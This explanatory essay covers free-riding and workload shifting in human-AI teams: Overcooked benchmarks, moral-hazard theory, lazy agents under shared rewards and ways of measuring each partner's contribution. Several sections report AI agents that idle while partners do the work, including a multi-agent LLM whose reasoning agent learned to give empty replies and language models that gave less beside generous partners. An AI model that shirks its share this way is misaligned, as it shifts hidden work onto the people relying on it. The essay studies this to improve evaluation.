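# Free-riding and workload shifting in human-machine teams: why a shared task reward misleads and how to measure who does the work

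## What a shared task reward measures and what it leaves out

A shared task reward is one score for the result of a team's work, which every partner receives in full whatever each of them did. Researchers use such scores to train machines that work with people, and then to judge how well the two work together. The usual test is Overcooked, a two-player cooking game in which each soup served earns 20 points. Suppose a person fetches the onions, fills the pot, plates the soup and serves it every time, while the machine's cook stands in a corner. Both players receive the same full score as they would if they had split the cooking and served the same number of soups.

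The total makes the machine in this example look like a good partner, but it is not one. The roles could also be reversed, with the machine cooking and the person standing by. In either case, the total correctly counts the soups but does not measure cooperation.

### Overcooked and two of its kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, based the research version of the game on a commercial video game of the same name. Two cooks move around a small grid. At each timestep, a player can step in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. The players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, take the soup out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. A pair's score is its total at the end of the round, which lasted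 400 timesteps in the original simulations.

A player can hold only one item at a time, so a player working alone needs nine interactions per soup: three to pick up onions, three to drop them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and deliver it. Whether one player can do all nine depends on the floor plan.

In the Counter Circuit layout, the kitchen is a loop around a central counter, and a player can walk the whole loop, cooking and delivering alone. It is faster for one player to pass ingredients across the counter to the other, as Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In the Forced Coordination layout, a barrier splits the kitchen into two rooms. The player on the left can reach the ingredients and dishes but has no pot. The player on the right has the pot and the serving area but can use only what the left player hands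 over.

Cooperation is required in Forced Coordination, where both partners must act to complete the task, but non-required in Counter Circuit, where one partner could complete it alone. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a problem as requiring cooperation if the group can solve it and no single member can. By this definition, cooperation is still non-required if the machine can finish the task alone but the person cannot. On such a task, only the person can idle without causing it to fail.

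A second player can still help when cooperation is not required. Where one agent is enough, Zhang and Kambhampati treat adding others as a way to improve efficiency, for instance by finishing sooner, and two good cooks in Counter Circuit will serve more soups than one. Required cooperation sets a minimum amount of work for each partner, but it does not make the work equal. In Forced Coordination, the left player must perform at least eight interactions per soup (picking up and handing over three onions and a dish), so the team cannot score if either player does nothing. But the left player can work slowly, and the right player may spend the round waiting.

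### The reward written as a function

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, describe human-AI cooperation as a two-player Markov game, a standard model of step-by-step interaction. It has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a rule $T$ that gives the next state, and a reward for each player. In the cooperative version the two rewards are the same function:

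$$R_1 = R_2 = R, \qquad R : S \times A_1 \times A_2 \to \mathbb{R}$$

The reward at each step depends on the state of the world and the joint action, which is the pair of actions the two players take. Each player tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s^t, a_1^t, a_2^t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Researchers usually report the undiscounted total.

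Overcooked's shared reward does not depend on who did the work. $R$ gives 20 for a delivery by either player. The eight interactions before the delivery affect the reward only through the state, and a pot with three onions in it is the same state whoever put them there. If the person performs all nine interactions, five, or none, and the soup arrives at the same timestep, the return is identical, so the split cannot be worked out from the total. A designer could write an $R$ that gives more when player 1 delivers, because the joint action lists the two players' actions separately, but since $R_1 = R_2$, both players would still receive the same number.

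A different way of writing the players' interests makes the omission easier to see. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each player $i$ the utility

$$u_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i)$$

where $R$ is the shared reward and $c_i$ is a private cost that depends only on the player's own action. Two teammates can have the same $R$ and very different $u_i$. A benchmark that reports the team's score reports the first term and drops the second. For two players with the same cost function, Qu and colleagues define the degree of free-riding as the gap between the costs the two expect to pay. That suits their symmetric games. It would be a poor general definition, since it would also count a sensible division of labour in which one job happens to be heavier.

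### Four kinds of unequal work

*Free-riding* means receiving the team's reward while contributing much less than one could, because the partner does the work. Qu and colleagues produced a clear case with two machine agents in a grid game modelled on Overcooked, where an agent lost 0.2 points for each movement and the team gained 10 for placing an onion in the pot. They trained pairs of agents with a standard learning algorithm, and in all 30 training runs, one agent ended up avoiding movement and collecting a high reward from its partner's effort. People also free-ride. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of a team member who relies on colleagues' documentation and writes none. Free-riding is tempting because the whole team benefits from each member's effort, but only that member has to make it.

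*Social loafing* occurs when a person puts less effort into a task in a team than into the same task alone. For example, a proofreader might read every line of a manuscript when working alone but skim once a program is reading the same pages. If the proofreader still catches more errors than the program, this is loafing without free-riding, and comparing only the two partners with each other would not reveal it.

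*Workload shifting* moves work such as checking, repairing or explaining from one partner to the other without the team's score showing it. In a cramped kitchen, Carroll and colleagues watched agents that had trained only with machine partners carry soup along one fixed route even when a person stood in the way. The people learned to stand somewhere else. In a ring-shaped kitchen, collisions continued until the human gave way. In both kitchens, the human did the avoiding for both players. The researchers label these informal observations as speculation, but a participant in the experiment by Strouse and colleagues described much the same thing, saying that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

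*Specialisation* is an unequal or divided split of work that improves the result because the partners' skills or positions differ. Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages layout also illustrates this, with each player in a separate room. One room has the ingredients next to the pots and the serving area far away, and the other has the reverse. The sensible plan is for one player to fill pots and the other to serve, which would make a count of deliveries extremely lopsided for a good reason. This plan is optional, however, because each player can complete the whole cooking process in their own area, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out.

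In the same layout, Carroll and colleagues' training went badly from one of the two starting positions, and the resulting agent left most of the hard work to the simulated human it was paired with. An uneven split of work in the same kitchen can therefore result from a good plan or from an unhelpful partner, and neither the score nor the unevenness is enough to tell which.

### How researchers score human-AI teams

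Carroll and colleagues used total reward as "a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that high returns in their game depend on good coordination. This assumption is reasonable for the Forced Coordination layout but much weaker for Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues later found that reward tracked the dependence between partners' actions closely in Forced Coordination but only weakly in Counter Circuit.

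Results from Strouse and colleagues give reason for caution about using a shared reward as a measure of teamwork. Their best agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per round with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human play. With an untrained, randomly initialised network as its partner, it still averaged 8.6, about four fifths as many. These averages cover five layouts, including Forced Coordination, so the untrained partner must have contributed something. The people in the study were also paid for the team's total. They earned ten cents for each dish served, regardless of who carried it, as the paper words the rule.

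Team reward remains the main measure. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares its agents by the total mean reward they reach with human participants. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. For their own study, they recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two loop-shaped kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Every participant played one round of 200 timesteps with each of six kinds of agent. The study's main result is average return, on which the researchers' own method came first.

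Besides measuring the return, the study surveyed participants after each round. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether the agent adapted to them, was consistent, acted like a human, got in their way and was frustrating, how well it coordinated, and whether they enjoyed playing with it. Participants also rated the winning agent the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least in the way. Zhang and colleagues also examined the agent's internals, from which they could roughly estimate the human partner's skill.

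Surveys of this sort can pick up differences that the score misses. In the earlier study by Strouse and colleagues, participants clearly preferred one of two kinds of agent, although both reached statistically indistinguishable scores with human partners. But neither the return nor the seven ratings record who placed the onions. An agent that stands in a corner all round never gets in anyone's way and is perfectly consistent. The items on adaptation and coordination would probably reveal the problem if the person noticed it, but a player busy watching a pot may not.

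Some researchers deal with the problem by restricting which layouts they test. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only layouts where high performance needs collaboration "rather than independent solo routines". These include Forced Coordination, but also Asymmetric Advantages, where either cook in the standard two-player version can reach an acceptable score alone, though a high score may well need both. This approach also leaves out tasks that one partner could do alone, where it is most important to know who does the work because much real work is of this kind. The alternative is to record the split directly. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) did so and found that people took over more of the deliveries while the team's performance stayed flat.

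### The argument for evaluating AI together with people

All of these studies include a person, or a model of one, in the team, but most AI evaluation does not. In the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call the prevailing practice the "Replacement Paradigm", in which researchers test an AI working alone against a human working alone and consider the problem solved when the AI wins. They want the field to ask how much more a person can achieve with the AI than without it.

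Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from incentives. They say developers build what benchmarks reward, so solo benchmarks favour systems that replace human labour over systems that make it more productive, which would likely displace workers and increase inequality. Solo benchmarks also do little to reward skills that matter only with a partner, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a team less useful, because people find it harder to predict. The premise that benchmarks steer development is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue for it without measuring it, and they note that economists have seldom studied how leaderboards and publication norms influence the direction of research.

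The proposal keeps solo tests as a cheap first screen, followed by tests with simulated human partners and then, for systems close to deployment, tests with real participants. This is partly a response to the objection that human studies are slow, expensive and noisy. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated people probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and emotion. That is a serious gap for studying free-riding and loafing, because a simulated partner that never gets tired or bored cannot show whether a real one would stop checking the machine's work.

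Team evaluation done this way would only partly reveal who did the work. The proposed measures fall into three groups. The first, team task performance, covers the quality and efficiency of the result, and on its own it misses the same things as a shared task reward. The other two, human-centred outcomes and collaborative fluency, include mental load, appropriate reliance on the AI and the overhead of communicating with it. These would detect a fair amount of shifted work, but none of the proposed measures records which partner did which part.

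The first benchmark they sketch improves on the list. Participants would fix real issues from open-source software projects under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, both together in real time, and both working at different times. Researchers would also test people without the AI on separate problems, before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. Overcooked scores usually lack the two solo conditions. If the pair resolves no more issues than the AI alone, and takes just as long, then whatever the person did does not show up in those results.

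## How a team earns full reward while one partner does most of the work

Suppose three teams, each with one person and one machine, play Overcooked in a kitchen where either player can make a whole soup alone. Each team delivers six soups and scores 120 points. To measure who did the work, an observer counts six steps per soup: placing each of the three onions in the pot, fetching a dish, plating the soup and delivering it. A soup takes nine interactions in all, but the observer doesn't count picking up the three onions. Each team's six soups therefore take 36 counted steps.

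| Team | Soups | Shared points | Human's steps | Machine's steps | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 120 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 120 | 33 | 3 | 92% |
| C | 6 | 120 | 4 | 32 | 11% |

In Team A, each partner cooks three soups alone and hands nothing to the other, so they split the work evenly without cooperating. In Team B the person does nearly everything, and in Team C the machine does. The 120-point score also doesn't show what Teams B and C might have scored if the idle partner had helped.

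One partner can carry a team like this because each soup adds to the team's total, no matter who makes it. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) draws on older work in psychology and economics that sorts group tasks by how individual contributions combine. In an additive task, the result is the sum of what the members do. In a "best-shot" task, the best individual performance determines the result, as when two people look for the same bug and either can find it. In a "weakest-link" task, the worst performance determines it, as when soldiers must march at the pace of the slowest. An idle partner ruins the score on a weakest-link task, so the problem is visible in the score, but on additive and best-shot tasks a capable partner can cover for an idle one.

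Teams B and C can arise from two causes. Effort may have a downside for the idle partner, so that it benefits from slacking. Or the idle partner may be a learning machine that gains nothing by slacking but never learned to help, because its training did not penalise idleness.

### When effort is costly and the partners split the output

Economists call the first cause moral hazard, which means that people do less than they should when others bear part of the loss and cannot see their effort. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the classic treatment for groups.

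Suppose two workers split the value of their output equally. One of them could work an extra hour, which would add 10 to the output and require effort that the worker counts as a loss of 6. The team as a whole would gain 4. But the worker would receive only 5 of the 10, for a net loss of 1, and so doesn't work the extra hour.

Changing the shares only shifts the incentive to skip work from one worker to the other. With 70 per cent of the output, the first worker would gain 7 from the hour and would work it. The second worker, with 30 per cent, would gain only 3 from a similar hour and would skip it if the effort outweighed that gain.

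Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, works through the proof that no way of dividing the output solves this. Each worker $i$ chooses an effort level $a_i$, bears a cost $v_i(a_i)$ and receives a payment $s_i(x)$ that depends only on the total output $x$:

$$\pi_i = s_i\big(x(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big) - v_i(a_i), \qquad \sum_i s_i(x) = x$$

The second equation is the budget-balance condition, under which the workers divide exactly what they produce. Suppose the effort levels that create the most value, after subtracting everyone's costs, require some effort from every worker. The theorem shows that no budget-balanced rule can then make those levels an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

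Suppose both workers are working the extra hour, and either could save 6 by skipping it. If one did, output would fall by 10, but the payment rule depends only on total output, so it cannot cut only that worker's pay. To deter both workers, it has to cut each one's pay by at least 6, for a total of 12, while budget balance allows total pay to fall by only 10. An equal split would still keep workers from skipping some less costly hours. But at the most valuable effort levels, the last bit of effort costs each worker about as much as it adds to output, so deterring $n$ workers takes total penalties of about $n$ times the lost output.

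An owner outside the team can prevent free-riding by withholding pay when output falls short. Suppose full effort from both workers produces 100 and costs each of them 30. The owner pays each worker 40 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise, so a worker who slacks saves at most 30 and loses 40. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms whose ownership is partly separate from labor an advantage over partnerships. However, Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the solution does not generally work when workers dislike risk.

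An all-or-nothing target can also secure the same total output with a lopsided split of the work as with a fair one. One worker could do so much extra that it cost 39, while the other did correspondingly less and output still came to exactly 100. Neither would gain by changing course, because the first would give up a profit of 1 and the second would lose 40 by slacking further.

*Joint Production in Teams*, a later discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, considers teams of $n$ workers whose output has $m$ separate dimensions. It finds that a budget-balanced rule can generally bring about the best levels of effort if $m$ is greater than the total number of effort choices divided by $n - 1$. Two workers who each choose only how hard to work would need an output with at least three dimensions. Recording more than the total output can therefore correct the workers' incentives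 as well as help an outsider see what happened.

Moral hazard applies to the people in a human-machine team, since they get tired and bored. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that it applies to the machine too. They compare the machine to a student on a group project who shares the grade and rationally leaves the work to others. They suggest modelling an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, largely because the company behind it faces that trade-off. For example, a provider that charges a flat subscription receives the same fee however much computing it uses on a request.

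As preliminary evidence, they cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to two design changes that let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. This is reasonable evidence that a provider may trade some quality for cheaper, faster answers, but weak evidence on whether the model itself considers money. The effect on users could be much the same either way, because they may have to check and repair the output when the machine skips work to save computing.

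### When effort costs the machine nothing

The usual Overcooked agent is rewarded with the team's full score, while Holmstrom's worker gets only a share of what the team earns. If an extra hour of the machine's work adds 10 points to the team's score, the machine's reward goes up by 10, with nothing subtracted for effort. A game designer can give every player the full value of each improvement because points are not limited the way a team's money is.

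A shared reward with no penalty for effort therefore removes the incentive to slack. The penalty for movement in Qu and colleagues' grid game restored it. Without such a penalty, the machine in Team B gains nothing by leaving 33 steps to the person, and it would earn more by helping if that produced a seventh soup. But it also loses nothing, since it collects 120 points for three steps. Whether it starts to help depends on what it learns, and that learning can go wrong in several ways.

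The first is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that agents in a team struggle with this because they cannot tell precisely how much of the shared reward came from their own actions.

Q-learning, a standard training method, makes the difficulty concrete. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that follows from action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

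$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero. The machine is standing still when the person delivers a soup, so $r$ is 20. If we ignore future rewards, the machine's estimate for standing still rises from 0 to 2. The next time this happens, it rises to 3.8. Picking up an onion when nobody is delivering earns no immediate reward, although it may help the team far more than standing still.

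With enough experience, the machine's estimates of the reward for standing still and for working should become accurate. The person's soups arrive either way, so they raise both estimates, and the difference between the two is the machine's own contribution. But this difference may be small compared with the variation in the person's cooking. It also appears only if the machine happens to complete a useful sequence of actions, such as placing the third onion in a pot that would otherwise have waited.

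Du and colleagues say that weak credit assignment can make some agents complacent over time. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem, a name their review traces to a 2018 paper by Peter Sunehag and others. The name doesn't imply that the agent wants to avoid work. To address the problem, Sunehag's paper proposed value decomposition, in which each agent has its own value estimate and training requires the estimates to add up to the value for the whole team. Other methods, including difference rewards, compare the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently.

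In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) trained five independent agents to fight together in a version of the video game StarCraft with few rewards. Only two learned to shoot. The other three were lazy agents that wandered around the map and received the same team reward.

Pina and colleagues' remedy multiplies the reward in each agent's update by 1 if the agent plausibly helped to cause it and by 0 if not. When a trained model made these judgements in StarCraft, all five agents took part in the shooting. In a hunting game, a rule of thumb gave agents credit for a capture only if the prey had been in view just before. The rule is crude, since an agent could stand near the prey, watch and still get credit. The trained model agreed with the rule 68 per cent of the time, and nearly all its mistakes gave credit where the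 rule gave none. The researchers regard such mistakes as fairly harmless in training, because an agent that gets undeserved credit is no worse off than under ordinary training. However, these mistakes would be a serious flaw for anyone trying to find out who did the work.

### Why learners settle for working apart

An agent may also assign credit correctly and still fail to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that in a game with one shared reward, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be far worse. Two players with the same goal can therefore be stuck in a poor arrangement that neither can improve alone.

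Researchers call one version of this trap a *shadowed equilibrium*. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) includes a small example that translates easily into a kitchen. Suppose one player can either cook alone or leave onions on the counter for the partner, and the other can either cook alone or collect onions from the counter. The team's reward depends on the combination:

| | Partner works together | Partner cooks alone |
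|---|---|---|
| **Player works together** | 10 | 1 |
| **Player cooks alone** | 1 | 5 |

Working together gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner chooses to work together. The player's expected reward is $10p + (1-p)$ from working together and $p + 5(1-p)$ from cooking alone. Working together is better only when $p$ is above 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

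An untrained partner choosing at random between the two options would meet that threshold. In real training, a random partner is less likely to cooperate, because only a few of the many possible ways to act fit the joint plan. If one in ten of the partner's random choices fits, working together earns 1.9 on average and cooking alone earns 4.6. Both players then learn to cook alone. After that, a player who tries the counter gets 1 instead of 5, so the better plan looks even worse than it did at the start.

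A partner's random experiments also make cooperation harder to learn. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the chance that at least one of $n$ agents is acting randomly at any moment as $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is each agent's own rate of experimenting. For two agents that experiment 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 19 per cent. Even a good plan will therefore often fail in training if it depends on both partners doing the right thing. Some methods give more weight to the best results an action has produced, but they can treat a lucky result as successful cooperation.

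A central evaluator that sees what every agent does during training may not prevent this problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested one in the Climb Game, a small game with the same kind of trap. The evaluator could represent the value of every combination of actions, including the best one, but the agents still fell into the trap because each had to choose its action without being able to rely on the other's.

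According to Biswas and colleagues, agents trained for Overcooked fall into this trap and miss a partner's attempts to cooperate because their training rarely explored cooperative strategies when one player could manage alone. The trap leads most directly to Team A, where the two cooks work separately. It could also lead to Team B, because a machine's first clumsy attempts to help in a narrow kitchen may block the person's path and leave the team one soup short, which makes standing in the corner look like the better choice.

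### How people repair the score

A person working with an idle machine usually notices that the task isn't getting done. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may make up for such a partner by doing more of the work, and that the resulting high team reward hides the machine's failings.

Suppose Team A's machine suddenly cuts its work from 18 steps to 3. If the person still did 18, the team would complete 21 steps, enough for three soups and three steps of a fourth. The score would fall from 120 to 60, and anyone reading it would know that something was wrong. But the person sees the empty pot and fills it, and these 15 extra steps bring the team back to six soups and 120 points, the same position as Team B. The person's extra work has prevented the drop in score, which was the only way to detect the machine's cutback from the score alone.

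People also have a reason to do the machine's share of the work when their pay depends on the team's total score, as it did in the study by Strouse and colleagues. The better the human partner, the less an evaluator can learn about the machine from the score. If the machine is still learning, the person's extra work also prevents the drop in reward that might have taught the machine to do its share.

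The person can also leave the work to the machine. In Team C, the machine delivers the soups whether or not the person helps, so the person can save effort without losing pay. Two causes combine here. The person faces the temptation to shirk that Holmstrom described, and the tireless machine keeps the team's reward from falling if they give in. Experiments on human loafing test whether people do give in.

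### A lazy partner in a team of language models

Language models can fall into the same pattern. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a framework in which two agents solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A "meta-thinking" agent breaks the problem down, sets goals and monitors progress, and a "reasoning" agent does the calculations. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. Training rewards only the final answer and applies that reward to every turn by both agents.

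After training, the reasoning agent often gave an empty reply, or summarised or copied what its partner had written. The meta-thinking agent produced almost the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising because the agents act in sequence, so an empty reply immediately leaves the partner with less to build on.

To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model from attending to one turn of the conversation and checked how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the blocked turn had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then steadily declined towards zero, while its partner's grew.

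This was hard to see from the scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair got 75.0 per cent right and the trained pair 74.4, a difference of three problems. With the smaller of the two main models tested, the pair's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 52.0 per cent, even as one member did less and less of the work. A comparison with a single agent showed the problem more clearly. The same model, trained alone with a related method, averaged 55.1 per cent, which was better than the pair.

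The study traces part of the problem to a detail in the training formula. To stop long conversations from dominating, the formula divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, so each turn counts for one half in a two-turn conversation and one quarter in a four-turn one. If both end in the same correct answer, training generally reinforces each turn of the shorter one more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns and so got more reinforcement, which in effect favoured doing less even though the reward didn't penalise effort.

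This account is more convincing for correct answers than for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues say that when a short and a long conversation both end in a wrong answer, the short one receives a smaller penalty. But their own formula gives each turn in the short conversation more weight, so the penalty per turn should be larger. The bias towards laziness would then depend on how often the team succeeds.

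Simply telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the MATH500 score to 75.6 per cent and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it. The full remedy has three parts:

- Training no longer divides by the number of turns.
- Each turn earns extra credit for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar turns in other conversations, an idea borrowed from Shapley values.
- The reasoning agent can discard its earlier work and start again, and it earns credit when doing so makes a correct final answer more likely.

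With all three changes, the MATH500 score in this comparison was 78.4 per cent and the average over the seven benchmarks was 58.4, now above the single agent. Both agents' influence grew during training. On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, the full method scored 52.3 per cent. That fell to 45.3 without the influence credit, to 47.9 with the division by turns restored, and to 50.6 without the restart option. Encouraging both agents to contribute therefore seems to have improved the answers as well as evening out the work. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a confident mistake can change the partner's next turn as much as a good idea can.

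### Giving less beside generous partners

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had language models play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. The game resembles the earlier experiments, but its rewards work differently. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If not, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player.

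One of the five models tested, Grok 4.20, gave about 35 units per player, well above an equal share, when it played the standard version of the game only with copies of itself. Huynh and colleagues then placed other models in groups with one to five Grok players. Most gave less as the number of Grok players rose. With five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units, about half of an equal share, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also dropped below 20. Qwen3-235B's contributions did not decline in this way.

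Huynh and colleagues call this free-riding, and it fits the definition, but some of it was sensible. Five players giving 35 units each would contribute 175, far more than the target. Claude Haiku and Gemini mostly stopped giving once the pool was full, when any more would have been wasted. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave less while the pool was still short, which is closer to relying on others.

The cause is harder to determine because the researchers chose how many Grok players sat at each table but kept each model in a fixed block of seats, so the effect of the mix of players can't be separated from the effect of their positions. Among tables with the same mix, larger opening gifts from Grok were associated with smaller total gifts from Claude Haiku and Gemini, but Huynh and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Four of the five models also kept giving when the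 risk of catastrophe was zero and a gift could only reduce their own payoff, so they were not carefully calculating their self-interest.

Generous partners also hid a shortfall, much as the person does in Team B. Qwen often gave nothing in the last round. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, who almost always gave exactly their share, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok players, who gave more than they needed to, could still reach the target with a Qwen player.

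This game differs from a shared task reward because each player keeps the units it does not give. When the group succeeds, a player who gave 10 units ends up with 30, and one who gave 35 ends up with 5. Within a group, whoever gives less can expect to earn more, unless the group misses its target and catastrophe is certain. Like Holmstrom's workers, who bear the burden of their own effort, players give up something of their own when they contribute. Under a shared task reward alone, an Overcooked machine gains nothing by leaving the onions to its partner. If it idles while a person works hard, the cause must be how it learned, or a penalty for movement, time or computing that someone added to its reward.

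## Testing what each partner can do alone and adds to the team

Teams A, B and C all scored 120 points, so an evaluator cannot tell from the scores who did the work. A simple next step is to test each team's person and machine separately. The solo results show whether the task needed two partners, and comparing them with the team's result gives an estimate of how much each partner adds.

### When a task needs both partners

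The 2016 version of *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, which Zhang and Kambhampati wrote with Sarath Sreedharan, states the condition for required cooperation formally, for a planning problem with four parts:

$$P = \langle V, \Phi, I, G \rangle$$

Here $V$ is the set of variables that describe the world, such as the location of each onion. $\Phi$ is the set of agents, each with its own possible actions. $I$ is the starting state and $G$ is the goal. The problem is *k-agent solvable* if some group of $k$ agents has a plan that leads from $I$ to $G$. It requires cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable.

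The most obvious cause is a difference in what the agents can do. Delivering a package to a house in another city takes a plane and a truck, because the truck can't fly and the plane can't drive from the airport to the house. A job that needs both photographs and rock analysis takes two rovers if neither has the instruments for both. Agents may also differ in where they can go, as the two cooks do in Forced Coordination. These differences matter only when the task needs abilities that no single agent has, so a job that needs only photographs still takes one rover.

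Identical agents can need each other too. In the paper's burglary example, burglars want to move a diamond from one room to the next. Taking the diamond locks the door between the rooms, and the only switch that opens it is in the second room. A lone burglar who takes the diamond is trapped with it. Two burglars succeed if one takes the diamond while the other waits by the switch, even though they have the same abilities and never have to act at the same moment.

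For identical agents, the paper's main theorem shows that a solvable problem can require more than one agent only if it has at least one of two features. The first is a change that an agent cannot reverse, as when a robot has every ability the job needs but too little battery to finish. The second is a *causal loop*. In the burglary, the burglar's position determines whether he can take the diamond, taking the diamond locks the door, and the locked door limits the burglar's position. One agent may still be able to solve a problem that has these features.

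Checking whether a problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as solving the planning problem itself. The paper reports that most of the problem types in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners needed several agents only for efficiency. Counter Circuit's weakness as a test of cooperation is therefore common outside Overcooked.

The formal definition leaves out skill and time. It depends only on whether a plan exists, so a kitchen where one cook could make soup does not require cooperation, even if a particular person cannot work out how to do it alone. It also treats actions as instantaneous, while a round of Overcooked has a time limit. If each partner can make at most five soups alone in a round, the task requires both of them only when the target is six or more, so an evaluator should set the target before testing anyone.

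### Running each partner alone

A *solo baseline* is what one partner achieves on the same task with no partner, or with one that does nothing. In Overcooked, an evaluator would run rounds of equal length in the same kitchen under five conditions:

- the person alone
- the person with a second cook who never moves
- the machine alone
- the machine with a second cook who never moves
- the person and the machine together

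Testing with a motionless cook shows how much a partner obstructs just by taking up space. If a person makes five soups in an empty kitchen and four with a motionless cook in the corridor, the obstruction reduces output by one soup. Subtracting four from the team's result then gives the value of the machine's actions, and subtracting five gives the value of having the machine in the kitchen at all. Pairing the machine with a motionless cook may also reveal that it depends on its partner, for example if it waits for an onion that the cook never brings. An untrained network like the one Strouse and colleagues used is a poor substitute because it moves aimlessly and may help or obstruct by accident.

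If either partner can reach the target alone, the task does not need both, and a good team score is weak evidence of cooperation. If neither partner scores any points alone, the task may need two players, or both partners may lack the skill. Testing a practised third player alone can usually show which explanation is right. People get better as they play, so half the participants should start with the solo rounds and half with the team rounds.

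### Difference contribution and the Shapley value

A partner's *difference contribution* is the team's result minus the result without that partner. If $v(1,2)$ is the team's result and $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ are the two solo results, then

$$D_1 = v(1,2) - v(2), \qquad D_2 = v(1,2) - v(1)$$

The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of what a member adds over every order in which the group could assemble. Two partners can arrive in only two orders. Partner 1 adds its solo result if it arrives first and its difference contribution if it arrives second, so

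$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

and the formula for partner 2 swaps the labels. The next table gives the three teams some solo results, counted in soups, and works out both measures.

| Team | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Difference contribution, human and machine | Shapley value, human and machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
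| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 4.5 |

In Team C, the machine makes six soups with or without the person, so the person's difference contribution is 0. The person makes three soups alone, so the machine's difference contribution is 3. The person's Shapley value is the average of 3 and 0, or 1.5, and the machine's is the average of 6 and 3, or 4.5.

A partner's difference contribution is what the team would lose if that partner left. The partners' contributions need not add up to the team's result. In Team B they add up to two soups, although the team made six. In Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone, each player's difference contribution would be the whole result, so for a team that made six soups the contributions would add up to twelve. Shapley values always add up to the team's result, which makes them more convenient for dividing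 a bonus.

Both measures are also noisy, because they compare separate rounds. If the team and solo scores each vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about one soup, eight rounds in each condition leave a standard error of about half a soup on the difference. The machine's contribution of one soup in Team B would be only just distinguishable from zero.

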